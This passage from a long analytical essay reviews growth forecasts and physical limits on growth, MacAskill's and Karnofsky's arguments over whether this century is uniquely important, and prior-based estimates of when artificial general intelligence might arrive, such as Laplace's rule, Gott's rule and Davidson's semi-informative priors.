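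On this account, the theory of accelerating growth was right about most of history, and it also explains why the acceleration ended. It fits the world better than it fits the United States, where output per person had grown steadily for 140 years before 1960. World population growth sped up greatly over that period, so if more people mean faster progress, American growth should have sped up too. One possible reason it didn't is that most of the additional people lived in countries that did little research. The world economy could still accelerate as one country after another industrialised, but only until the last of them caught up.

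### More researchers for the same growth

Rich countries kept growing partly by moving more people into research. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is now more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their method is to split growth into two parts:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

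In a 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the whole American economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. They measured growth by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while TFP growth had fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, cancer and heart disease, and steeper ones inside many firms. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

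Research effort can't keep rising like that if people have to do the research, because it has been growing much faster than the population. Bloom and colleagues' estimate, as Roodman reports it, is that research productivity falls by 3.1% for every 1% that technology improves. If research effort then stayed constant, TFP growth after t years would be

g / (1 + 3.1·g·t)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Starting from 1% a year, growth would halve in about 32 years and be down to 0.3% by 2100. This is a more pessimistic forecast than steady growth, and it assumes that machines do not take over the work of researchers.

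In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had risen. Firms with more patents still grew faster, but average growth fell once the researchers controlled for patenting. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, then ideas are as easy to find as ever, and something else is holding growth back. That would change how a government should respond to slow growth, but it wouldn't change the forecast much, because the economy still gets less growth from each researcher.

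Roodman argues that growth can accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find. In his example economy, growth can keep accelerating unless each 1% improvement in technology reduces the new technology that a given investment produces by more than 9%. When he adapts Bloom and colleagues' data to this model, the reduction is only about 3%. But his example assumes that more output still leads to more people. If families become smaller and population no longer responds to output, the threshold drops to about 1.6%, and a 3% reduction is enough to stop the acceleration.

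### Growth by constant amounts

Economists usually assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that it grows by a constant amount. They compare two models of TFP, written here as A:

exponential: next year's A = A × (1 + g)

additive: next year's A = A + b

In both models the trend, g or b, can drift slowly over time. The American data run from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. For each year, Jones and colleagues used the trend up to that point to forecast TFP ten years ahead. They then scored each model by the probability it had given the actual result. They started by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being the better one. The additive model's probability stayed near 10% until the 1970s, then climbed to almost 100%.

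In a repeat of the test on 23 countries from 1950 onward, the additive model forecast better in all but one. It also predicted American productivity more accurately than professional forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

After the war, American TFP rose each year by about 0.025 of its 1947 level. The table continues that line to 2100.

| Year | TFP (1947 = 1) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
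| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% |
| 2026 | 3.0 | 0.8% |
| 2100 | 4.8 | 0.5% |

Output per hour grows faster than TFP, because better technology makes it worth buying more equipment. By 2100 it would be about twice today's level, compared with 3.5 times if it grew by 1.7% a year. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), showed that incomes on this path rise by ever larger amounts even as the growth rate falls toward zero. It also gave a reason these gains might shrink. By one estimate, 20% to 40% of the growth in American output per worker over 60 years came from letting women and black men into jobs that suited their talents, which a country can do only once.

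A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique of the 2022 paper. According to the critique, exponential curves do better over longer periods in a fair comparison, and the additive model's recent success has more to do with how each model treats random errors. Jones and colleagues can partly answer this, because the additive model's typical error was still about a third smaller when they ignored the uncertainty and compared only the central forecasts. But they tested only two models, and they accept that one with weaker acceleration than the exponential might do as well. In a later version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they now call growth "conditionally additive".

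Additive growth can't describe the whole of history. If we extend the American line backward from 1890 at the rate of that time, productivity reaches zero in 1831. The yearly gain must therefore have been smaller before 1890, and Philippon finds that it jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He links the last two jumps to industrial revolutions, the most recent driven by electricity. Growth is additive between jumps, but he puts the chance of a new jump at 0.5% to 1% a year. That makes the chance of at least one by 2100 roughly 30% to 50%, so growth could speed up this century even under this model. The jump would probably be modest by the standards of the AI debate. The largest so far, in the 1930s, raised productivity growth to about 3.3% a year, far below the 30% that counts as explosive. Philippon thought that exponential growth in services was nearly impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

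### This can't go on

Karnofsky's reply to people who expect steady growth is that it can't last. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year, his estimate for countries that are already rich. The economy would then double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, he divides a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

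(4.5 × 10^12 suns × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5 × 10^69

Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so the true number of atoms is probably lower. Even with the higher number, each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Importing atoms from outside the galaxy wouldn't help, since he thinks nobody could leave it within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light.

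The matching calculation for energy starts from world use of 12 terawatts, assumes growth of 2.3% a year, and reaches its limits sooner.

| Energy use would equal | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| The output of solar panels covering all land, at 20% efficiency | 275 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface | 400 |
| The entire output of the sun | 1,350 |
| The output of 100 billion stars like the sun | 2,450 |

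Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power station on Earth with the sun's output would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's.

Karnofsky sees three ways today's growth could end. In stagnation, growth slows until the economy stops getting bigger. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy approaches the physical limits, which would take no more than about 250 years even at 100% a year. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills everyone or shrinks the economy so badly that it never again grows as it does today. He considers stagnation less likely than an explosion because the long-run record shows growth accelerating.

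### Whether value needs matter

Many readers objected that economic value is not made of atoms. A better song or medicine can be worth more than an old one without using more material. One reader pointed out that comparing money with atoms gives odd results even today. Jeff Bezos has about $3 billion for each of his organs, but we can't infer from that how rich someone can be.

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that value could grow without using more matter, and asks how much better life would have to become. Suppose the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^8 times that output. Now suppose every atom in the galaxy was a person having a year like that. The total would be 3 × 10^78 times today's output, which 2% growth would reach in about 9,150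 years. After another 1,200 years at that rate, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still.

He says this doesn't prove that such growth is impossible. But if people ever learned to create that much value, he would expect them to redesign experience itself and get close to the limit quickly, rather than improve experience by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems right about the far future if growth means a real increase in everything people value. Official statistics could keep showing 2% growth for some other reason.

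Another reader proposed counting information instead of atoms. Physics seems to limit how much information a region of space can hold, and the reader put the galaxy's maximum at about 4 × 10^106 bits. Starting from a single bit, growth of 2% a year would reach that limit in about 12,400 years. The exact limit matters little because steady growth soon exceeds even enormous numbers. If the galaxy could support a trillion times as much value as Karnofsky assumes, growth could continue for only another 1,400 years.

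### What a distant limit implies about this century

Karnofsky is therefore very probably right that today's growth can't continue for 10,000 years. But a forecast of steady growth until 2100 requires it to last only another 74 years, less than 1% of the roughly 8,200 years before it would reach his limit. If we knew only that growth must change sometime in those 82 centuries, and considered each century equally likely, the chance of a change in any particular century would be about 1.2%. Someone doing the same calculation in 1900 or 2200 would get almost the same number of years remaining.

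He concludes from the limit itself only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. That supports the claim that our era is special, but not that this century is. His argument for an explosion soon has to rely on the historical acceleration, which stopped in the 1960s.

The energy limits are closer. An economy confined to the Earth could not increase its energy use by 2.3% a year for more than about 400 years. But growth in energy use could slow while output kept growing, especially if population levelled off, and the slowdown would not have to involve anything dramatic.

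A gradual decline in the growth rate would satisfy all these limits, and Karnofsky allows that growth may "fall gradually from here". If the growth rate halved every century, starting from 2%, the economy would level off at less than 20 times its present size. Additive growth, in which output rises by the same amount each year, would satisfy the limit on atoms without ever stopping. If American productivity grew this way for 8,200 years, output per hour would be about 430 times as high as today, rather than 3 × 10^70 times.

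## The view that our own century is unlikely to be special

Even if the limits on growth make our era special, our century may not be. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argues that we should start from a very low probability that the present is special. His title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would decide whether humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy.

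MacAskill describes two views that could lead someone to agree with Parfit. One is that we are passing through a dangerous period, which began when people invented weapons that could destroy humanity and will end when we learn to control those weapons or settle other planets. The other is that someone will soon build an AI more intelligent than all of humanity, and that its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will then determine the rest of the future. MacAskill associates the second view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI.

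### What counts as influence

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then instead of investing it. He asks whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or leave it to their successors. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

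Influence, in MacAskill's sense, is narrower than importance because it also depends on what a person can know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future of humanity, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have kept him out of politics was influential, even if they did nothing. MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, perhaps the top million, out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

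### A random member of humanity

His first argument uses what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Before looking at any evidence, we should reason as if each of us were a random member of everyone who will ever live. If n people will ever live, then

chance of being among the m most influential = m/n

We already reason this way about other traits. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so if we know nothing else about a Scot, the chance that they are among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 1 in 54,000.

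If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. MacAskill estimates that a trillion trillion people are still to come if humanity settles a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, which lowers the chance to 1 in a million trillion. Raising the chance from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if we are in that group as if we are not. For a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, this ratio is about 3, and on one common scale a ratio of 100 counts as decisive. The case for either view of the present consists of informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill doubts that these can provide evidence so much stronger than a trial's.

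Evidence can sometimes easily overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe what we see when someone deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a conclusion like this "fishy", because another explanation is not too improbable and would make the result likely. When an argument leads us to think we live at the most influential time, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly. We notice what is happening around us more than the distant past or future. People who want more work on preventing extinction also have a motive to believe the risk is high.

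MacAskill gives the example of the Chinese statesman Li Si, who in the third century BCE urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), lists other periods that might have given people seemingly strong evidence of the same kind, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. If such evidence misled people in even one of the last hundred centuries, its false-alarm rate is at least 1%, so it is at most 100 times as likely to appear in a special century as in an ordinary one.

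This estimate is more useful than the comparison with medical trials because it is about how often people have made this particular mistake. But it treats all evidence of living in a momentous time alike. Li Si had no reason to think that a machine might soon do scientific research, so we can learn little from his mistake (if it was one) about how often that kind of evidence misleads people. More generally, Karnofsky argues that somebody may well live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it.

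### The average of a fraction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that a vast number of people will follow us. If we knew it was true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit thinks the present matters so much because our survival is in doubt.

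Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is vast, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. This changes the result of the random-sample argument. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. For a given N, the chance that we are among the million most influential of them is 1/N. Since we don't know N, we have to average 1/N over the possibilities, and the result can be very different from 1 divided by the average N.

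Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion will follow. The average N is then about 10^18, and 1 divided by it is about 1 in a million trillion. But the average of 1/N is at least

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. This is a mathematical correction, and it is right. It doesn't make us any likelier to be influential if the future is long, however, because nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which there is almost nobody left to compete with us.

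If we also compared ourselves with people in the past, the chance would be at most about 1 in 100,000, since at least 100 billion people have already lived. Mogensen thinks this does little to help MacAskill's argument, because someone deciding whether to save needs to compare the present only with the future, and MacAskill himself believes that we are more influential than anyone before us.

### The doomsday argument

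The same random-sample assumption leads to a much stranger conclusion about how many people will ever live. Suppose we think totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion are equally likely, and about 100 billion people have been born so far. A random person's chance of having our place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is, so our place is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. We would then have to be 99.9% sure that only about 100 billion more people will be born, which would take less than 800 years at the present rate.

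This is the doomsday argument, and many people see it as evidence against the assumption behind it. The argument predicts the end of humanity without using any information about asteroids, diseases or weapons. When a billion people had lived, the same reasoning would have made our ancestors 95% confident, wrongly, that the total would never exceed 20 billion. Defenders can answer that a method that is right for 95% of people has to be wrong for the earliest 5%, but this does little to reassure anyone who suspects they are in that 5%.

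The usual fix is to add a second principle, the self-indication assumption, which makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it. In the example, the larger total then starts out 1,000 times as likely as the smaller one, and the two effects cancel exactly. MacAskill accepts this assumption even though it makes us favour theories with huge populations before anyone has tested them. He says that his own argument differs from the doomsday argument because we can still ask whether we are among the most influential people after the doomsday argument has been resolved.

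That is true, but the repaired calculation uses the fact that we know our place in the birth order. This makes us a random sample of the first 100 billion or so people rather than of everyone who will ever live, so our chance of being exceptionally influential depends on whether early people tend to be.

### Why early people might matter more

Like the reader who defended Karnofsky's galaxy essay, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the real surprise is how early in human history we live. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. If roughly a tenth of the people born so far are alive now, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as living this early.

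There are also good reasons to expect early people to have unusual influence. A single disaster can kill a species that lives on one planet, but not one spread over stars too far apart to affect each other. Extinction and the permanent victory of one set of values can each happen only once, so if either happens early, it can't happen later. MacAskill adds that anyone today can reach almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message would take 100,000 years to cross a settled galaxy. He thinks living on one planet should raise our estimate of our own influence a great deal. But humanity might stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case these reasons apply equally to our distant descendants.

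Even a small risk of extinction would make this century stand out if the future is long. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving for a trillion years, which is 10 billion centuries. A 0.1% risk of extinction in each of about 9,200 centuries would be enough to lower the chance of survival to 1 in 10,000, so no more than about 9,200 centuries could be that dangerous. A 0.1% risk this century would therefore put it among the most dangerous one in a million. Someone who finds that unbelievable has to conclude either that the risk this century is far below 0.1% or that humanity has almost no chance of lasting so long.

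Ord, in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, proposed a prior that falls over time. He starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events of unknown frequency. If something has failed to happen in n periods, its chance of happening in the next one is

1/(n + 2)

If *Homo sapiens* is 2,000 centuries old, the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that the decisive event comes this century. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone ever born is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he favours. Much weaker evidence would then be enough to make it likely that the event comes this century.

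MacAskill replied that the rule fails for most superlatives. The first person ever born would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even if billions more were sure to follow. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one because one of the three must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that can happen just once, such as extinction.

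Ord acknowledged that his rule also fits the past poorly, since at the outset it gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the decisive event. A uniform prior has the opposite problem. Another commenter pointed out that it would have made it almost incredible that humans reached the Moon within their first million years. A third commenter averaged several simple priors, allowed for causes coming before effects, and estimated a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, or 0.2% for each century.

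That is close to MacAskill's own final figure. In 2019 he put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range very unstable. He later told a reader that the 2020 paper had not changed this. The reader objected that getting from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 100,000, and that MacAskill's evidence consists of informal arguments about growth and living on one planet. If informal arguments can raise the odds that much, it is hard to see why others about AI could not raise them another hundredfold.

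### Counting centuries

Karnofsky counts centuries instead of people, which keeps the numbers manageable. Depending on who counts as human, our species and its ancestors have existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the prior probability that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

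He then narrows the question to when a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin. If it will begin within the next 100,000 years, the chance that it begins this century is the 1 in 1,000 already mentioned. A 10% chance that it begins within 10,000 years gives the same figure.

Against these priors, Karnofsky believes there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. He starts with his two-thirds chance that AI able to automate research arrives by 2100. If it does, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events, which brings the figure to about a third. He gives at least another 50% chance that whatever replaces them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy, which brings it to about a sixth.

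To see how much evidence this takes, we can use Bayes' rule in the form

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A chance of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The ratio needed is therefore 999/4, or about 250.

| Assumption | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% |
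|---|---|---|
| 1,000 centuries in all | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| 100,000 centuries in all | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Billions of years of civilisation | below 1 in 10 million | above 2.5 million |
| Galactic civilisation begins within 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |

Suppose one of 1,000 centuries is the most important, and the people living in it are certain to see evidence like ours. For our century to have a 20% chance of being that one, only four of the other 999 can have evidence just as good. With 100,000 centuries, the limit is still four, out of the other 99,999.

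MacAskill's false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten misleading centuries out of 999. The chance that ours is the real one would then be 1 in 11, or 9%, just below Karnofsky's range. So they disagree less about the strength of the evidence than about the starting probability, and even their starting probabilities are closer than they look. MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument for our being influential. He writes that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in our 10,000-year period. Spreading that 10% evenly over the period's hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as Karnofsky's figure.

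The figure of 1 in 1,000 already takes into account how early we live and how fast growth is in our time, so we can't count those facts again. The remaining factor of 250 has to come from other evidence, such as the details of AI research.

### Whether influence is still rising

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on any prior, is that people have become more influential over time because they know more. He expects this to continue, so he thinks the most influential people are probably still to come. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They could do nothing about most threats to humanity, and they thought slavery was natural. We would rather they had left their money to us than tried to improve the distant future themselves, and our descendants may feel the same about us. Even in 1970, nobody had described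 nuclear winter, and hardly anyone had studied the ethics of creating future people.

Mogensen finds this surprising, since people in 1600 could affect everything that has happened since, including us. The argument works only if most of that influence counts as investment, and MacAskill doesn't make clear what does. Recruiting people who want to help everyone impartially is investment, but changing a society's values through a religious institution seems to count as direct spending. The obvious definition, that anything done for the sake of the distant future is investment, would make everything MacAskill wants to compare count as investment.

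It is also unclear whose knowledge we should use to judge how influential past people were. MacAskill says we should judge the expected good of past actions by our own beliefs, yet he calls past people less influential because of what they believed. Mogensen suggests resolving this by asking what past people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and then judging that choice by what we know.

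His most damaging objection remains even if we settle the definitions. A person deciding whether to spend or save needs to know which does more good now. Suppose a pound spent has always done as much good as a pound invested, and both do ten times as much good now as in 1600. Spending has become far more effective, but there is still no reason to wait. MacAskill shows only that spending has become more effective.

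More knowledge can also come too late. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that the first people to work on a neglected problem often achieve far more than better-informed people who join once the field is crowded, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. Shlegeris pointed out that if savings really can grow for centuries, early savers have vastly more influence than nearly everyone after them. The random-sample argument gives us reason to doubt that we hold such a privileged position, so MacAskill can't easily use that argument to recommend saving.

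### Transformative AI without the most important century

These priors all apply to the claim that this is the most important or most influential time. People often confuse that with the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century. Transformative AI only has to match the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and we can recognize how large that impact was without believing that the eighteenth century was the most important in history.

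Suppose ten revolutions of that size will happen over the next 10,000 years, each in a different century. An average century then has a 10% chance of containing one, but only a 1% chance of being the most important of the hundred. The two claims are connected by

chance of both = chance that AI arrives × chance that its century is the most important, if it does

Multiplying Karnofsky's two-thirds for the first factor by 1 in 100 for the second gives about 0.7%. So someone can think that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2100 and still agree with MacAskill that this is very unlikely to be the most important century.

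The low prior does count against an early date for people who think that transformative AI would settle the rest of the future. If they are sure that a century in which it arrives has at least a 50% chance of being the most important one, and they see only a 0.1% chance that ours is the most important, they can't give transformative AI more than a 0.2% chance of arriving this century. MacAskill uses this reasoning against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose account makes the first superintelligence the decisive event in history. But he could equally keep the early date and drop the assumption that one event decides everything. His definition of the most important century also makes an early date easier to reconcile with the low prior, because a century could bring transformative AI without giving anyone a good way to spend money on influencing it.

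### MacAskill's more recent view

MacAskill has since become much more willing to believe that the present is special. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. After writing about the hinge of history, he had informally compared outside-view predictions with inside-view ones, and found that the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had kept a more formal record, and acknowledged that forecasters with the best general track records did not share his views. A tally made from memory may leave out inside-view forecasts that failed, so it is modest evidence for the inside view.

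*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, considers how AI might produce a century of technological progress in a few years. MacAskill was still working on the transition to superintelligence in February 2026, when he recorded the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026).

He changed his estimate of the evidence without withdrawing the argument about random samples, and he now has a reason for singling out the next five to ten years that his 2020 paper lacked. Companies are raising their spending on AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. They can do that only once, because spending can't keep growing so much faster than the economy. If progress depends on spending, it should be unusually fast while the increase lasts, though it could still fall short of transformative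 AI.

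## What seventy years of trying to build AI imply about the next decades

Priors based on counting centuries leave out the history of AI research. Researchers have been trying to build a machine with general intelligence since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. Sceptics argue that after seventy years of failure, the field will probably keep failing for a long time. Karnofsky replies that a few decades of failure are weak evidence. He thinks that this early in the effort, we should stay fairly open about whether the task will take decades or thousands of years.

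### Laplace's rule

The rule that Ord adapted for decisive events can quantify this disagreement. Laplace devised it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. The sun rose on 100% of those days, but three sunrises, for example, wouldn't justify certainty. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that this chance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises and approaches 100% as N grows.

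For AI, the repeated event is a year without success. If p is the unknown chance of success in a year, then

chance of T failures in a row = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^T dp = 1/(T + 1)

and the chance of T + n failures in a row is 1/(T + n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n years fail too, given that T years already have. Subtracting that from 1 leaves

chance of success in the next n years = n/(T + n + 1)

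Counting from the Dartmouth project, T is 70 in December 2026. The rule then gives AI a 10/81 (12%) chance of arriving in the next 10 years and a 100/171 (58%) chance of arriving in the next 100. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. The rule gives a 22% chance that AI is less than 20 years away and a 19% chance that it is more than 300 years away, so it hardly favours either the forecaster who expects AI in 20 years or the one who expects it in 300.

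These results depend heavily on when the count begins. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considers several starting points. The table applies Laplace's rule to similar ones.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Next 10 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 27% | 79% |
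| 1956, the Dartmouth project | 70 | 12% | 58% |
| 1941, the first programmable computer | 85 | 10% | 54% |
| 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 376 | 2.6% | 21% |
| 10,000 years ago, the start of civilisation | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The chance for the next decade varies by a factor of 270, although the facts about AI are the same in every row. The ancient Sumerians' failure to build a thinking machine tells us almost nothing about our own chances. This weakens the last row, even if one sees AI as completing people's long effort to save themselves work. Davidson suggests giving less weight to years in which little research could happen. If each year counts in proportion to world population, the seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to only 168 modern ones, and the chance for the next decade is 4%. Weighting by economic growth instead makes them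 220 years, and weighting by technological progress makes them 139. A very early start therefore justifies a lower estimate, but not one as low as 0.1%.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula in 1993 by a different route, which Gott restated in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007). If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing the middle 95% of it. In that case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. More generally,

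chance that it lasts at least Y times its present age again = 1/(1 + Y)

People have tried to build AI for seventy years without success. If we are observing this run at a random point in its duration, it has a 12.5% chance of ending within 10 years and a 59% chance of ending within 100. The 95% range for the time remaining is from under two years to 2,730 years. The run could also end because people give up, so the chances of success are lower than these figures.

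Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day his paper came out. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. The rule's predictions for the 313 world leaders in power that day were right for 295, wrong for 17 and undecided for one. That is close to the expected 95%, but the top of each predicted range is 1,521 times the bottom, so most guesses this wide would succeed.

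The rule assumes that nothing is special about the moment of observation. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. People who ask when AI will arrive may instead be observing near the end of the wait. If interest grows as the technology gets closer, most of the people who ever ask will ask late, and the rule will overestimate the time left. But false alarms also attract interest, so a rise in interest doesn't necessarily mean that AI is close.

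Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises a more basic objection. The argument from a random moment works for something whose age you don't know. Once you learn its age, you can rule out every shorter total lifetime, but the relative probabilities you gave the longer ones shouldn't change. The forecast then comes from those probabilities rather than from the assumption that you are observing at a random moment.

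One of Gott's own predictions shows the difference. In 1996 he estimated when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, which they had last won in 1917. His rule gave them a 10% chance of doing so by 2005. Caves calculates that the chance would have been 26% if every team were equally likely to win each year. The White Sox won in 2005, which proves little, but the second estimate is better because it uses the number of teams. Caves would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable timescale. Gott answers that he uses it when he doesn't know the timescale, whether or not there is one. Whether to apply the rule to AI then depends on whether we know anything about how long such projects take.

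### How hard the task looked in 1956

Davidson thinks we know a little more than Laplace's rule assumes. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Laplace's rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are too high to believe for such an ambitious project. They also depend on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a different correction for events spread over time.

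Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but lowered the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/F, the formula becomes

chance of success in the next n years = n/(T + n + F − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2. To choose F, he compared AGI with four other groups.

| Comparison | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
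| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | about 10, of which he expected fewer than one in two decades | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | how often an open one is solved in a given year | about 1/170 |

He found the first comparison the most relevant, but all 11 of its examples succeeded, so it provides little evidence about projects that failed. The cautious figure allows for this and amounts to a 25% chance of success within a century. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settled on 1/300 and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable, but he described all the arguments as fairly weak.

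If the chance of building AI in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Under Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2, they lower it to 1/72.

| | Laplace, first-year chance 1/2 | Davidson, first-year chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 12% | 2.6% |
| Next 100 years | 58% | 21% |
| Wait until the chance reaches 50% | 71 years | 369 years |

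Two people can look at the same seventy years and one can expect AGI to take decades while the other expects centuries, depending only on how hard they thought the task was before anyone tried it. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have expected from the outset that it would take many centuries, because no one could get a figure that low from the record of failure alone. The start date also matters less when the first-year chance is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI in the next decade from 2.6% to only 3.0%, but more than doubles the chance under Laplace's rule.

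### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a handful of people and very little computing power. Davidson therefore also counted effort, treating each 1% increase in all the AI research ever done as a separate attempt. He assumed that a first-year chance of 1/300 suited a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. From the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was then

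(2.5 × 16)/(2.5 × 64 + 2.5 × 16 + 299) ≈ 8%

which is twice the 4% he got from counting years.

His other measure was the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. The price of computing had fallen about 100-billion-fold since 1956 and spending was rising fast, so there would be many more attempts by 2036. His central estimate using this measure was 15%, partly because he also drew on guesses about how much computation a human childhood or the evolution of intelligence involved.

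He gave the three counts equal starting weights, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and then adjusted these weights for the failure to build it so far. Karnofsky reports the results for three dates.

| AGI by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
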